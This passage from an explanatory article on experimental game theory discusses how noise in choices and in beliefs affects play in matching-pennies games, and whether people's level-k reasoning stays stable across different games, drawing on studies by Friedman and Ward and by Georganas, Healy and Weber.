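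Column players erred mainly in their beliefs. Row players chose Up only about half the time when X was 80, but column players expected nearly all of them to choose it. Row players predicted column players much more accurately. Friedman and Ward then estimated what people would have chosen without noise in their choices or without noise in their beliefs. Noise in choices mattered more for row players, and noise in beliefs more for column players. In a 2024 revision, Friedman and Ward conclude that the two are equally important overall.

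However, asking about beliefs can change behavior. When X was 5, row players chose Up 40% of the time in the first part and 61% in the second. Friedman and Ward attribute such differences to the belief questions. Stated beliefs may therefore be a better guide to how people choose after thinking about their opponents than to how they would choose otherwise.

### Does a person's level carry over to other games?

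Friedman and Ward's students also played games in which one player had a dominant action and the other could do well by anticipating it. Students in the row role thought there was a 56% chance that an opponent would anticipate their dominant action, compared with 33% for students in the column role. Opponents did so about 78% of the time. Everyone had seen the same games and roles were assigned at random, so playing the row role seems to have made students expect more sophisticated opponents. A person's level may therefore depend partly on what they have just been doing.

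Sotiris Georganas, Paul J. Healy and Roberto Weber tested the stability of levels more directly in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015). They estimated each person's level in two families of games, one about undercutting an opponent and the other about guessing. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and people's levels in one family were not correlated with their levels in the other. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the other. Separate tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict levels either.

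This agrees with Cooper, Fatas and colleagues' finding that the distribution of levels is more stable than any one person's level. So a researcher can use level-k to predict how a population will behave, but not which people in it will reason furthest.

Friedman and Ward found some stability across games. The sophistication they inferred from students' beliefs in the matching pennies games was strongly correlated with the students' beliefs in the games with a dominant action. Those measures came from the same session and used stated beliefs, while Georganas, Healy and Weber inferred levels from choices. If choices contain additional noise, they could hide a stable tendency in how people think about others. Measuring both beliefs and choices in the same two families of games would help separate unstable reasoning from noisy choice.
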